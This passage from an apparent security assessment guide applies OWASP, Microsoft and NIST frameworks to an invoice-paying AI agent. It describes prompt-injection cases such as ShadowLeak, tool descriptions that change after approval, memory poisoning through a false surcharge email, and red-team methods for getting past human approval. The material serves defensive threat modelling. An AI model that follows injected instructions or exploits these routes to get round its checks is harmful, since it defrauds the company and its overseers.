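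The invoice agent's job involves all three. The company can't remove any of them, but it can limit them so that the combination is harmless. The redesign already does much of this by granting permission per invoice and limiting replies, so an attacker who succeeds with an injection can steal little.

Blocking images in the dashboard wouldn't stop every attack of this kind. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed in early August. A hidden instruction in an email told the research agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own browsers and computers might not have detected it. The company should switch off any web browsing that the invoice agent's hosted model offers, because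 those requests would bypass the gateway.

### The fall from fifth to tenth place

Improper output handling fell from fifth in OWASP's 2025 list to last in the 2026 edition, further than any other risk. The 2026 edition also widened the category to include terminals and automatically loaded images. Invicti says it fell because everything above it became more urgent. HackerDNA says OWASP moved it because developers understand the problem and can fix it with established methods.

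Both explanations are plausible, but the ranking can't confirm either. It combines a practitioner vote with incident counts, and neither measures how easy a problem is to fix. All five entries ranked below output handling in 2025 are now above it, including two that dropped a place themselves. Output handling now ranks below nine other risks across all kinds of applications, but this doesn't show that unsafe output has become rarer or less harmful.

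The count also depends on how OWASP's classifiers label multi-step attacks. Reddy and Gujral match the steps of EchoLeak to five entries in the 2023 list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. If a classifier recorded an attack like EchoLeak only as injection or disclosure, output handling would look less common than it is.

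Output can do damage in more places when the model is part of an agent, because most of it goes to software. At five tool calls per invoice, the gateway would receive 6,000 calls a month. If one in 1,000 contained something unsafe, that would be six a month, and the company would depend entirely on the receiving programs to catch them. The fix is well known, but it doesn't help a team that trusts the model's output because it considers the model part of its own system. For the invoice agent, checks on the model's output belong near the top of the list, partly because they are inexpensive.

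### Conclusions from permitted facts

The controls so far check whether a person may see a particular document or value. Sometimes the secret is a conclusion drawn from several facts that the person is allowed to know. Suppose a clerk is allowed to see that the company has hired a relocation firm, that the cleaning contract for one warehouse ends in June, and that a law firm has billed for advice on redundancies. If the clerk asks why the cleaning contract is ending, the agent might reply that the warehouse seems to be closing. That reply would disclose the secret even though every search was permitted and no program misused the output.

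An attentive clerk could always have inferred the closure from the three files, but few would have read them all. The agent can do so in seconds, and may mention the closure to someone who asked only about an invoice. The answer could also be wrong and still spread through the warehouse.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* includes differential privacy among its methods for limiting what people can infer. Differential privacy adds random noise so that no single record changes a result very much. It suits totals and averages, but a clerk who asks what the company owes a supplier needs the exact amount. The purpose check that *AGL-1* recommends might help more, for example by limiting a question about one invoice to that supplier's files. However, clerks could then no longer make legitimate comparisons between suppliers unless they could declare a different purpose, and the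 software would have no good way to check whether the declaration was true.

For the few suppliers where even the fact that the company uses them is sensitive, such as the relocation firm, the company can keep their files out of the index and have a senior clerk handle their invoices by hand, perhaps 15 a month. Somebody has to decide which suppliers belong in that group before their first contract reaches the archive, and a clerk may still notice that a supplier is missing from the index.

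## What OWASP's separate list for agents adds

Much of the agentic list will look familiar to a reviewer who has finished with the OWASP LLM list. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already written about excessive agency but wanted to cover agent security in more depth.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name an example for only six of the list's ten entries, and one of the six is EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated without any known victims. It is therefore a little generous to present the list as a response to incidents, as they do, or to contrast it with academic theory, as TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) does. They also give no counts, so the examples show that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

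### The ten entries

The third column of the table is a judgement, and some entries could go in another category.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Compared with the LLM list | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do | Restates prompt injection | Applies |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in a harmful way or order | Extends excessive agency | Applies |
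| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with authority it inherited or kept | Extends excessive agency | Applies |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent changes the agent's behaviour | Extends supply chain | Applies once the agent uses outside tools |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Restates improper output handling | Doesn't apply, as it can't run code |
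| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False text stored earlier affects later work | Extends data and model poisoning | Applies |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges or alters messages between agents | New | Doesn't apply |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through others | New | Doesn't apply |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Extends misinformation | Applies |
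| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose while appearing legitimate | New | Applies |

ASI07 and ASI08 apply only to systems with at least two agents, so they would matter here if the company split the work among an agent that reads invoices, one that checks contracts and one that schedules payments. Someone who could forge the message "contract check passed" could then get a wrong invoice paid, so the agents would have to sign their messages. Errors could also spread between agents. If the invoice agent wrongly reported that a supplier had gone bankrupt, the payment agent might stop all of that supplier's payments before a clerk noticed.

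If a supplier uses its own agent to write invoices, not much changes as long as the invoices arrive by email and the company trusts them no more than any others.

### Whose authority a call carries

In the redesign, the agent handles each clerk's request with that clerk's permissions, so the clerk who deals only with cleaning firms can no longer read the lawyers' record. ASI03 covers the risk that the agent keeps those permissions after the request is finished.

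PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* includes the case of an agent that keeps credentials or session data, which are then misused in later sessions. Suppose the head of accounts asks the invoice agent at nine o'clock for a summary of legal costs. To avoid a second login, the controller keeps the head's token, a string of characters that proves to other software who has logged in. At ten the cleaning clerk asks, without any trick or hostile text, what the company pays its lawyers. The controller attaches the saved token, and the finance system returns figures the clerk has no right to see. The log shows an ordinary query by the head of accounts.

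Handing over a whole token is risky even within one task. Auth0, an identity company, gives the example of a finance executive whose agent needs only that day's meetings but gets access to all the executive's emails and documents. Auth0 also mentions that a permission can change after the software checks it but before the agent uses it. If the cleaning clerk changes departments at noon, a permission the software checked at eleven may still work at three.

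The agent therefore needs its own identity. According to Trent, the five countries' agencies recommended in their May 2026 guidance that agents be treated as distinct principals, meaning parties with their own identity and rights. Each call the invoice agent makes for a clerk should identify both the agent and the clerk, and the gateway should allow the call only if both have the right to make it.

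- The head of accounts may change bank details, but the agent may not, so the gateway refuses a change that the head requests through the agent.
- The agent may look up any supplier when a clerk asks, but the cleaning clerk may not read the lawyers' record, so the gateway refuses that too.

The gateway should also hold the tokens itself, recheck the rights at every call and delete the tokens when the task ends. Each call for an invoice from the mailbox carries the agent's name and permission for that invoice only.

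If an older finance system accepts only one name per call, the gateway has to keep its own copy of the clerks' rights, which will sometimes be out of date. Checking each call separately can also miss a leak described in OWASP's guide to agent threats, in which an agent fetches sensitive data with one permitted tool and includes it in a reply that other people can read.

### Tools that change after approval

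OWASP and Microsoft disagree on whether the threat behind ASI04 is new. OWASP's guide to agent threats, whose current version came out in the same month as the agentic list, says that agent frameworks make supply-chain risks worse but create no new threat, because the LLM list already covers them. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls agentic supply chain compromise a novel failure mode. An attacker can change an agent's behaviour by changing a sentence, without touching any program file.

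That sentence is often part of a tool description, a short text in the model's context window that explains what a tool does and which inputs it takes. Many agents fetch these descriptions while they run, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting models to tools. Whoever operates an outside tool can therefore write text that the model reads before every task.

The invoice agent has so far used only the company's own tools. Suppose the company adds an outside service that checks suppliers' VAT numbers, and a security team approves it. A month later, the service's description includes a new request for the supplier's contract "to improve accuracy". The model may well include the contract in its next call to the service. A virus scanner would find nothing, and the security team would have seen only the earlier, harmless description.

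Microsoft counted 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software for 2025. It also cites 336 malicious plugins in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework launched in January 2026. Some of these plugins posed as trading bots and stole passwords. The figures don't show what share of tools are harmful, because they don't include the number of harmless ones, but they are enough to rule out automatically loading tools from a public marketplace.

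Microsoft recommends pinning each outside tool to one version and treating tool descriptions as code. In the invoice agent, the gateway should store a fingerprint of the description that the security team approved and switch the tool off if the text changes. It should also limit the tool's input to a single field of, say, 20 characters, so that the model couldn't send a whole contract. Legitimate updates to the description will also interrupt the VAT check until someone has read the new text, and clerks will have to look up numbers by hand in the meantime.

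A fixed description doesn't make the tool's answers safe. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes a tool for the code-hosting site GitHub that returns output suggesting further steps, which the agent carries out with its own credentials. The VAT service should therefore return only "valid", "invalid" or "unknown", and the gateway should discard anything else.

### False notes in memory

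The invoice agent keeps notes between tasks, and ASI06 covers what happens when one of them is false. In March, the cleaning firm sends an ordinary-looking email falsely saying that the accounts department has agreed to a 15% summer surcharge, and the agent saves this in a note. In June, the firm bills €4,600 instead of €4,000. The agent sees that the invoice doesn't match the contract, but accepts the higher price because of the note. A filter that examines only incoming mail would not stop this in June, because the June email contains nothing hostile.

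The controls from the redesign don't prevent this. The account number is correct, the invoice is below €5,000 and the total may be under the ceiling. Loading only the invoicing supplier's notes doesn't help either, because this note is about that supplier.

Memory mainly raises the damage from each successful attack. Suppose the model receives five hostile emails a month and follows one in 100, an average of 0.05 successful attacks a month. If each attack caused a single overpayment of €600, the expected loss would be €30 a month. If each left a note in memory that caused the same overpayment on twelve monthly invoices, it would cost €7,200 and the expected loss would be €360 a month.

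Published evidence shows that such attacks work, but it is less clear how well. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which crafted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and distorted its answers weeks later. Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's own and other deployed systems by attacking them, spent a year on agents before the 2026 update. It saw memory poisoning at "high frequency", often combined with indirect prompt injection, and found that one successful injection was enough because the agent itself carried the false text into later sessions.

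That is better evidence than a hypothetical scenario, but "high frequency" isn't a success rate, and skilled testers choose systems and methods that are likely to work. Even an exact rate would depend on what the experiment counted. An attack on the invoice agent costs money only if the model saves the false note, the controller loads it for a later invoice, and the model relies on it, so an experiment that counts saved notes will give a higher figure than one that counts wrong payments.

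Microsoft's original taxonomy of agent failures suggested three kinds of control: validating every memory update outside the agent, limiting which components can reach the memory, and restricting the format of what it holds. In the invoice agent, notes from the mailbox should have fixed fields for the invoice number, its status and whether there is a dispute. Prices should come only from signed contracts. Before the agent saves anything else, a clerk should see the proposed note next to the email it came from and confirm it. At two minutes each, checking 60 proposed notes would take two hours a month.

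The clerk may also believe the email, so notes should expire after 90 days and link to their source. A clerk who discovers one false note can then use the link to find others from the same sender.

### What Microsoft's taxonomy adds

Microsoft published its taxonomy in April 2025, eight months before the agentic list. The company drew on its own red-team tests, internal discussions and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as an attacker changing what an agent does, from safety failures that harm users or society. It also distinguishes failures unique to agents from older ones, such as bias, that matter more when an agent acts.

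The safety half covers failures that the agentic list mostly leaves out. One of Microsoft's examples is a system that gives some users worse service without being told to. The invoice agent might query invoices written in poor English more often than others, and so pay foreign suppliers late. This could happen without an attacker or an overly broad permission, but the company would be treating those suppliers unfairly and might not find out for months.

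The June 2026 update added seven failure modes, most of which have a close relative on an OWASP list.

| Microsoft's new mode | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | ASI04 |
| Goal hijacking | ASI01 |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | ASI03 and ASI07 |
| Visual attacks on agents that operate a screen | ASI01, but with a different route |
| Session context contamination | ASI06 |
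| Abuse of MCP and plugins | ASI02 and ASI04 |
| Disclosure of capabilities or architecture | Hidden context exposure, on the LLM list |

Visual attacks matter if the company ever lets the agent use the finance system by looking at the screen and clicking, perhaps because the system offers no other connection. An attacker could then put instructions for the agent in hidden or tiny text on a page. The gateway would also lose most of its value, because a click at a screen position contains no amount or account number to check.

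In session context contamination, text that an attacker introduces early in a long session biases later steps, none of which looks suspicious alone. The invoice agent starts a new context window for each invoice, so this mainly affects clerks' chats, where a pasted supplier email could influence answers for the rest of the day. Starting a new chat for each supplier is an easy remedy.

Microsoft's test results are more useful than the new categories. Its red team got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, by tiring people with requests or splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked minor. Some attacks began with an outside message and ended with stolen data, with no human action after the agent had started. Knowing tool names and approval rules helped the testers in many of the most damaging attacks, and they often got these details by asking.

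Approval requests should therefore show the actual tool call instead of the agent's account of it. The redesigned dashboard already shows the invoice and the recorded account number, but it should also present a payment in instalments to the clerk as one decision about the full sum.

### The Agent Control Standard

The invoice agent's gateway is custom software, and a company with agents from five vendors might need five gateways. The Agent Control Standard would give their checks a common form. According to Forkast, the standard originated at the security company Zenity. OWASP announced in September 2026 that its GenAI Security Project had received the standard as a donation. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the first public version, 0.1.0, to 27 May 2026. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the standard and sells products of this kind.

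The standard relies on hooks, which are points where the software running an agent pauses and waits for a decision from another program. Before a tool call, for example, the software sends the tool's name, the inputs and the identity involved to a "Guardian Agent". The Guardian can allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask about it or defer it. The invoice agent's gateway could do this job with its existing rules, because the Guardian doesn't have to be a language model.

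The draft conformance rules for the Agent Control Standard set a compulsory core and several optional profiles. The core requires hooks at the start and end of a session, when a message or other trigger arrives, before and after each tool call, and when the agent responds. With five tool calls per invoice, the hooks would produce 16,800 messages a month for the 1,200 invoices, which is a trivial load for software. The core also links each entry in the session's history to the previous ones with a fingerprint, which makes later changes to the chain visible.

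The draft's core requirements leave out much of what ASI04 and ASI06 call for. The draft only recommends hooks for reading and writing memory, so a product could meet the core requirements without reporting the false note about the surcharge. An optional profile covers an inventory of the agent's models, tools and memory stores, and a further profile covers changes during a session. Even that might miss the altered VAT service, because the draft's fields for a tool include its version and provider but not its description. The company would still need its own fingerprint check.

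The history has a similar gap because the core rules don't require its fingerprints to cover the content of each request. An investigator could show that the agent had called the payment tool at a certain point, but might not be able to prove that nobody had since changed the stored amount. A separate audit profile closes this gap.

Adoption of the Agent Control Standard is at an early stage. Its roadmap describes version 0.1 as a public preview, and plans a sample Guardian for version 1 and an agent that supports denial and modification for version 3. Pillar is adopting the standard across its own platform, but neither Fogel nor OWASP says how many deployments there are. The launch announcement still included a call for developers of agent platforms to take part, and without them a Guardian has no hooks to use.

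Microsoft has a competing Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so a buyer who sees "supports ACS" in a brochure should ask which one the vendor means. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) uses another competitor, AARM, which also intercepts agents' actions before they run. For now, the company should keep its gateway and ask vendors which hooks and profiles they support, particularly for memory.

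### Using the LLM list alone

A team that checked the invoice agent only against the LLM list would still find the changes that protect most of the money, including removing the tool for bank details and limiting each permission to one invoice. It would be more likely to miss the kept token, the altered tool description and the false note. The agent carries over or reloads all three between tasks, and a reviewer working through the LLM list can easily examine one request at a time and find nothing wrong. An experienced reviewer could file each problem under an LLM entry after noticing it, but the agentic list makes these problems harder to overlook.

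The agentic list adds modest work for a single agent. The reviewer can set aside ASI05, ASI07 and ASI08 in a few minutes and reuse earlier findings for ASI01 and ASI02. Skipping the LLM list would be worse than skipping the agentic one, because the agentic list has no separate entry for unbounded consumption or disclosure of sensitive information. A reviewer could easily overlook the 20,000 emails that run up the model bill, or a reply that reveals a competitor's rate to a supplier.

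The company should review the agentic list again whenever it adds an outside tool, a new kind of note or a second agent. OWASP's November 2026 guide for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, covers single-agent and multi-agent designs and would be a sensible place to start before splitting the invoice agent's work between agents.

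## Governing, testing and running the agent under the NIST framework

The redesigned invoice agent has narrow permissions, a gateway with payment rules and a memory that clerks supervise. But nobody has yet decided who is accountable for it, how much money it may lose, or whether it should be used at all. The AI RMF covers these decisions. Its four functions contain 72 subcategories, each briefly describing a result an organisation should achieve. The table lists the 28 that matter most for the invoice agent, grouped into eight documents.

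| Function | Subcategories | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 1.6, 2.1, 2.3, 3.2 | Responsibility sheet and inventory entry |
| Govern | 6.1, 6.2 | Terms for the model provider |
| Govern | 1.7 | Retirement plan |
| Map | 1.1, 1.5, 3.3, 3.5 | Statement of purpose and limits |
| Measure | 1.1, 1.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7, 2.11 | Test report |
| Measure | 2.4, 3.1, 3.3 | Monthly monitoring sheet |
| Manage | 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 2.1 | Release decision |
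| Manage | 2.3, 2.4, 4.1, 4.3 | Shutdown and incident plan |

NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, then go back and forth among the functions as they learn more. After a bad test result, for instance, the company may go back and narrow the agent's purpose.

### Govern: who owns the agent and who can stop it

The responsibility sheet names the head of accounts as the agent's owner because the accounts department bears the loss after a wrong payment and knows what a normal invoice looks like, though the IT department could also run the software. The finance director signs for the risk, because Govern 2.3 gives executives responsibility for such decisions. The sheet also assigns someone to read the log, which had no reader in the first drawing. Whoever edits the gateway's rules can't approve payments, which keeps oversight separate from operation (Govern 3.2).

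Any clerk may stop the agent, but only the owner may restart it. A needless stop creates a few hours of manual work, whereas several more payments may go out if a clerk has to find a manager first.

The inventory entry lists the model version, the tools, the accounts and any outside services. If somebody finds a flaw in the VAT-checking service, the company can see at once which of its agents use it.

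The company also needs terms with the model provider that cover notice before the model changes, how long the provider keeps the company's text, and how quickly it reports an incident. A large provider is unlikely to negotiate with a firm that processes 1,200 invoices a month, so in practice the company chooses a provider by comparing published terms. Under Govern 6.2, the company also plans for the provider's failure, either with a second provider it has already tested or with clerks who can take over.

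Published test results also vary in detail. VentureBeat compared what four developers disclosed about resistance to injection. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave results for four kinds of agent and showed how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through one kind of connection, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Disclosure may have changed with later models. The company should ask any provider which attacks it used, how often it repeated them, and whether the testers could adapt their attacks to the model's defences.

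The retirement plan is easiest to write before anyone depends on the agent. On the agent's last day, IT cancels its accounts and permissions, deletes its memory and the copied contracts, and keeps the log for as long as the company keeps its accounting records. Without a plan, an account that can schedule payments could stay active for years after the agent is shut down.

### Map: purpose, people and tolerable loss

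Under its statement of purpose and limits, the agent checks invoices against contracts, schedules payments that meet the rules, and answers questions about them. It doesn't choose suppliers, settle disputes or change bank details. The statement also serves as the written job description for the excessive agency test.

The STRIDE analysis treated the supplier as an outside party who might be lying. Map 1.1 also covers harm the agent might do to suppliers. A small cleaning firm that waits three weeks for €4,000 because the agent misread its invoice may have trouble paying its own staff. The agent also affects the clerks, who lose routine work and take on more of the difficult cases.

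For human oversight (Map 3.5), the statement records which payments the clerks see, what the dashboard shows them and how much time they have. Under the redesigned rules, they see about 300 payments a month and have three minutes for each.

Map 1.5 covers risk tolerance, for which the company has to choose numbers. Suppose it accepts up to €1,000 a month in wrong payments, none to an account outside the supplier records, and no delay of more than ten working days caused by the agent. The company could base the first figure on the clerks' record. If they lost about €800 a month to mistakes before the agent existed, €1,000 is a modest increase in exchange for the time saved, and demanding zero would hold the agent to a standard the department has never met.

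The company should also consider whether it needs a language model for all of this work. Manage 2.1 refers to "viable non-AI alternative systems". If 400 of the 1,200 invoices arrive as electronic files with fixed fields, ordinary software can check them against the contract prices. No language model would then read those files, so instructions hidden in them could not deceive one.

### Measure: attacking the model and the gateway

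Under Measure 1.1, the company should start by measuring the most significant risks and record the ones it can't measure. Payments to strangers therefore come first. The company can only record the risk that a clerk might infer a warehouse closure from three permitted facts, because nobody can count the inferences an agent might help people draw. Somebody who didn't build the agent should take part in the testing (Measure 1.3).

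The gateway is ordinary code, so it always gives the same answer to the same call unless the records it checks have changed. A tester takes the model's place and sends calls at the edge of each rule: a payment of €5,000.01, an account number that has been on record for 29 days, a second payment under one permission, a call made 16 minutes after the permission began. A few dozen such cases cover the rules quite well.

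The model needs a different kind of test because it may treat the same email differently from one day to the next. It is worth testing even behind a good gateway, because a deceived model can still overpay a genuine supplier, propose a false note for the memory or write a misleading summary for a clerk.

A US government experiment shows how much an agent's test results depend on the choice of attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released in January 2025, uses "hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection against an agent. CAISI staff ran the AgentDojo benchmark on an agent built with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The benchmark's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then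 developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat settings, which they weren't designed for.

CAISI also found that, across five harmful tasks such as running a malicious program or emailing a login code to a stranger, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the attacker could try each attack 25 times. Success rates differed widely between tasks. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, since stealing a user's files does far more damage than sending a harmless email. The invoice agent's test report should likewise have separate rows for overpayments, false notes and leaked prices.

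That model is long out of date, and later ones resist attacks better. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

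Three of the competition's findings apply to the invoice agent. Agents that call tools, as this one does, were easier to attack (4.8%) than agents that operate a screen (3.1%) or write code (2.5%). Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model worked on the others 44 to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. A tester should therefore collect attacks that have beaten strong models. Because the successful attacks left no trace in the agent's message, a clerk who reads only the summary may approve a fraud. This is another reason for the dashboard to show the original invoice.

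Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve in a single turn, which seems too strong. They reason that participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A fraudster writing to the invoice address would know much less, but the rates also average over beginners and first drafts, and a skilled attacker does better than the average participant.

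Results for newer models are harder to compare. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The remaining 2.87% can't be compared directly with Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5%, because the attacks were different. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. As a security vendor, PromptArmor has an interest in alarming results, but its tasks are closer to an accounts department's work than those in most benchmarks.

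### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the company's testers send the agent 300 hostile invoices and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all 300 attacks fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, because a higher rate would produce no successes less than one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

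The company expects 60 hostile invoices a year. At a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. So an agent that passes every trial could still have an almost even chance of being successfully attacked within a year. The true rate may be far lower than 1%, but the test can't show that. To show by the same reasoning that the yearly chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 3,500 trials without a success. A single success in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the success rate to about 1.6% and the corresponding yearly chance to about 61%.

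Testers can easily overstate the number of independent trials. If they write ten hostile invoices and make 30 small variations of each, and every variation of an invoice has the same result, they have only ten independent trials and the upper bound is 26%.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark of very strong attacks that succeeded on the first attempt 4.7% of the time, within ten attempts 33.6% of the time and within a hundred 63% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be about 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for a hundred, so repeated attempts are not independent in practice. Probably nearly every attack failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded after a few attempts. The company will therefore learn more about the invoice agent from 300 different attacks than from 30 attacks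 repeated ten times each.

More seriously, the bound holds only for attacks like those tested. The formula is valid only if the 300 invoices are a random sample of the hostile invoices that will arrive later. Fraudsters don't choose their attacks at random, and when one kind fails they try another. In CAISI's experiment, thousands more runs of the old attacks would have measured their 11% success rate more precisely but could not have revealed the 81% rate of the new ones.

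Willison (2026) drew a similar conclusion in June, after 6,000 attempts to trick an AI assistant had failed. The formula would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.05%. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

The company should therefore run two tests and report them separately. The first is a fixed set of known attacks, which it can repeat with little effort after every change to see whether the agent has become weaker. In the second, a skilled tester who knows the gateway's rules spends several days trying to break this particular agent. The report should give the number of different attacks, the attempts at each, the model version and what counted as success.

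The harm from a 1% attack success rate depends on the design. In the first design, a successful attack redirected two payments of €4,000 each, so 60 hostile invoices a year would cost an average of €4,800. In the redesign, a typical successful attack causes a €600 overpayment to a known supplier, and the average annual cost falls to €360.

### Reliability and behaviour in use

Most wrong payments will probably not result from attacks. To check whether the agent is reliable (Measure 2.5), the company runs it on 1,000 past invoices for which clerks have established the right decision. Suppose 50 contain an error, such as a wrong rate or hours that nobody worked. The agent queries 19 of the 950 correct invoices and accepts 5 of the 50 faulty ones.

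Its accuracy is then 97.6%, but a program that approved every invoice would score 95%, so the 5 missed errors are more informative. With the same mix, about 60 of each month's 1,200 invoices would be faulty, and the agent would miss 6 of them. If the average error is €200, the company could lose €1,200 a month, which is more than the €1,000 it decided to tolerate. Because the test included only 50 faulty invoices, the 95% range for the share missed is wide, from 3 to 22%, or about €400 to €2,600 a month. Hardly any reports on office tools give such a range, although the framework's text on Measure recommends stating the uncertainty of results.

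Under Measure 2.11, the company also checks for unfair treatment. Suppose 200 of the 950 correct invoices came from foreign suppliers, and these account for 12 of the 19 wrong queries. The agent would then query 6% of correct foreign invoices and less than 1% of the others, a difference that can't be seen in the overall rate of 2%.

During the first three months, the agent only proposes payments, and each one needs a clerk's approval. The company therefore collects 3,600 decisions made under real conditions, which show how clerks behave in a way that past invoices can't. But a clerk who sees the agent's proposal first may simply agree with it. For perhaps 200 of the invoices, a second clerk should decide without seeing the proposal, so that the company can count the errors that both the agent and the first clerk missed.

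After release, the monitoring sheet needs only a few numbers: payments clerks corrected, calls the gateway refused, supplier complaints and average waiting time. A sudden rise in refused calls may come from an attack, a changed model or a supplier's new invoice format, so the person assigned to the log has to look for the cause. Complaints belong on the sheet because suppliers notice some failures before the company does, and Measure 3.3 includes a way for them to appeal. Every query the agent sends should include a clerk's name and a telephone number.

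The company also needs to measure how attentively clerks review payments, since human approval was the safeguard Microsoft's testers got past most consistently. It could plant ten wrong payments a month among the 300 that clerks review, marking them so that the gateway blocks them from going out. If clerks catch nine a month in spring and five a month in autumn, the approval step has weakened, even if no real loss has occurred yet.

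Any of these results can go out of date. NIST (2026) announced in June that a mathematical proof extending the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. For the invoice agent, that means repeating the fixed attack set monthly and whenever the model, its instructions or a tool changes.

### Manage: release, shutdown and incidents

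The tests put the expected loss at €1,200 a month, which is above the limit, so the finance director has to decide whether to fix the problem, restrict the agent, change the limit or abandon the project. Raising the limit to €1,500 in response to the test result would be legitimate under the framework as long as somebody documented it, but it would largely defeat the purpose of the original limit.

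Suppose four of the five errors the agent missed were on scanned invoices. If 120 invoices a month are scans, sending them all to clerks takes up to six more hours a month. If the clerks catch the errors on the scans, only one of the 50 faulty invoices still gets through, and the expected loss falls to about €240 a month. The pattern is based on only five cases, so the testers should check it on new invoices before anyone relies on it.

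Under Manage 1.3, the company can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. It mitigates misread scans by sending them to clerks. It can transfer part of the fraud risk to an insurer, and it avoids the risk of revealing the relocation firm by processing that firm's invoices manually. It accepts small overpayments to known suppliers. The release decision lists the remaining risks (Manage 1.4) and expires after six months or when the model changes, whichever comes first.

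The finance system may still send payments that the agent scheduled before it was shut off. The stop button therefore has to hold those payments as well as block new calls at the gateway. Measure 2.6 includes response times for failures, which the company can measure in a drill. It may find that the software stops within a minute but the clerk on duty takes 40 minutes to find the instructions.

During a shutdown, clerks have to process the invoices. At six minutes per invoice, a week's 300 invoices would take 30 hours. A department that has cut its staff because of the agent may not have the time, and after two years some clerks may never have checked a contract price themselves. Reviewing 300 payments each month keeps them partly in practice.

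The incident plan should define an incident by its result. Traditional security plans focus on unauthorised access, but the invoice agent can pay the same bill twice with valid permissions. A wrong payment above a set amount, a disclosed price or any payment that bypassed a rule should start the same steps: stop the agent, save the log, contact the bank and tell the supplier concerned.

The responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users are less clear when the model itself is at fault. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says they still need clarifying. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Until there is clearer guidance, the company has to rely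 on its contract with the provider.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The AI RMF contains little specific to language models, so in 2024 NIST added the Generative AI Profile, which suggests actions for managing their risks under the same four functions.

The profile has twelve risk headings, which *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists. Six clearly apply to the invoice agent:

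- confabulation, the profile's word for false output that a model presents with confidence;
- data privacy;
- harmful bias;
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much;
- information security, which includes prompt injection;
- the value chain, meaning models, data and software from outside.

Other risks, such as obscene content or help with chemical or biological weapons, need only a line explaining why they don't matter here. The environmental impact of running the model and intellectual property perhaps deserve a paragraph.

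The profile would have helped a company that saw its tests only as a security exercise. Its "human-AI configuration" heading leads to the test with planted payments, and "harmful bias" to the comparison of foreign and domestic suppliers. However, the headings mostly cover what a model writes or how people use it, and none is specifically about actions an agent takes with its tools. An agent can pay a correct invoice twice without stating anything false, leaking anything or being attacked. An assessor who relied on the twelve headings alone could easily miss that failure.

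### Results without a pass mark

Under Measure 2.7, the organisation evaluates and documents the system's "security and resilience". The measure doesn't specify how many attacks to try, which ones to try, or what success rate would be too high. A company that sent three hostile emails and recorded the results could reasonably claim to have met it. Measure 2.6 does require the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself under Map 1.5.

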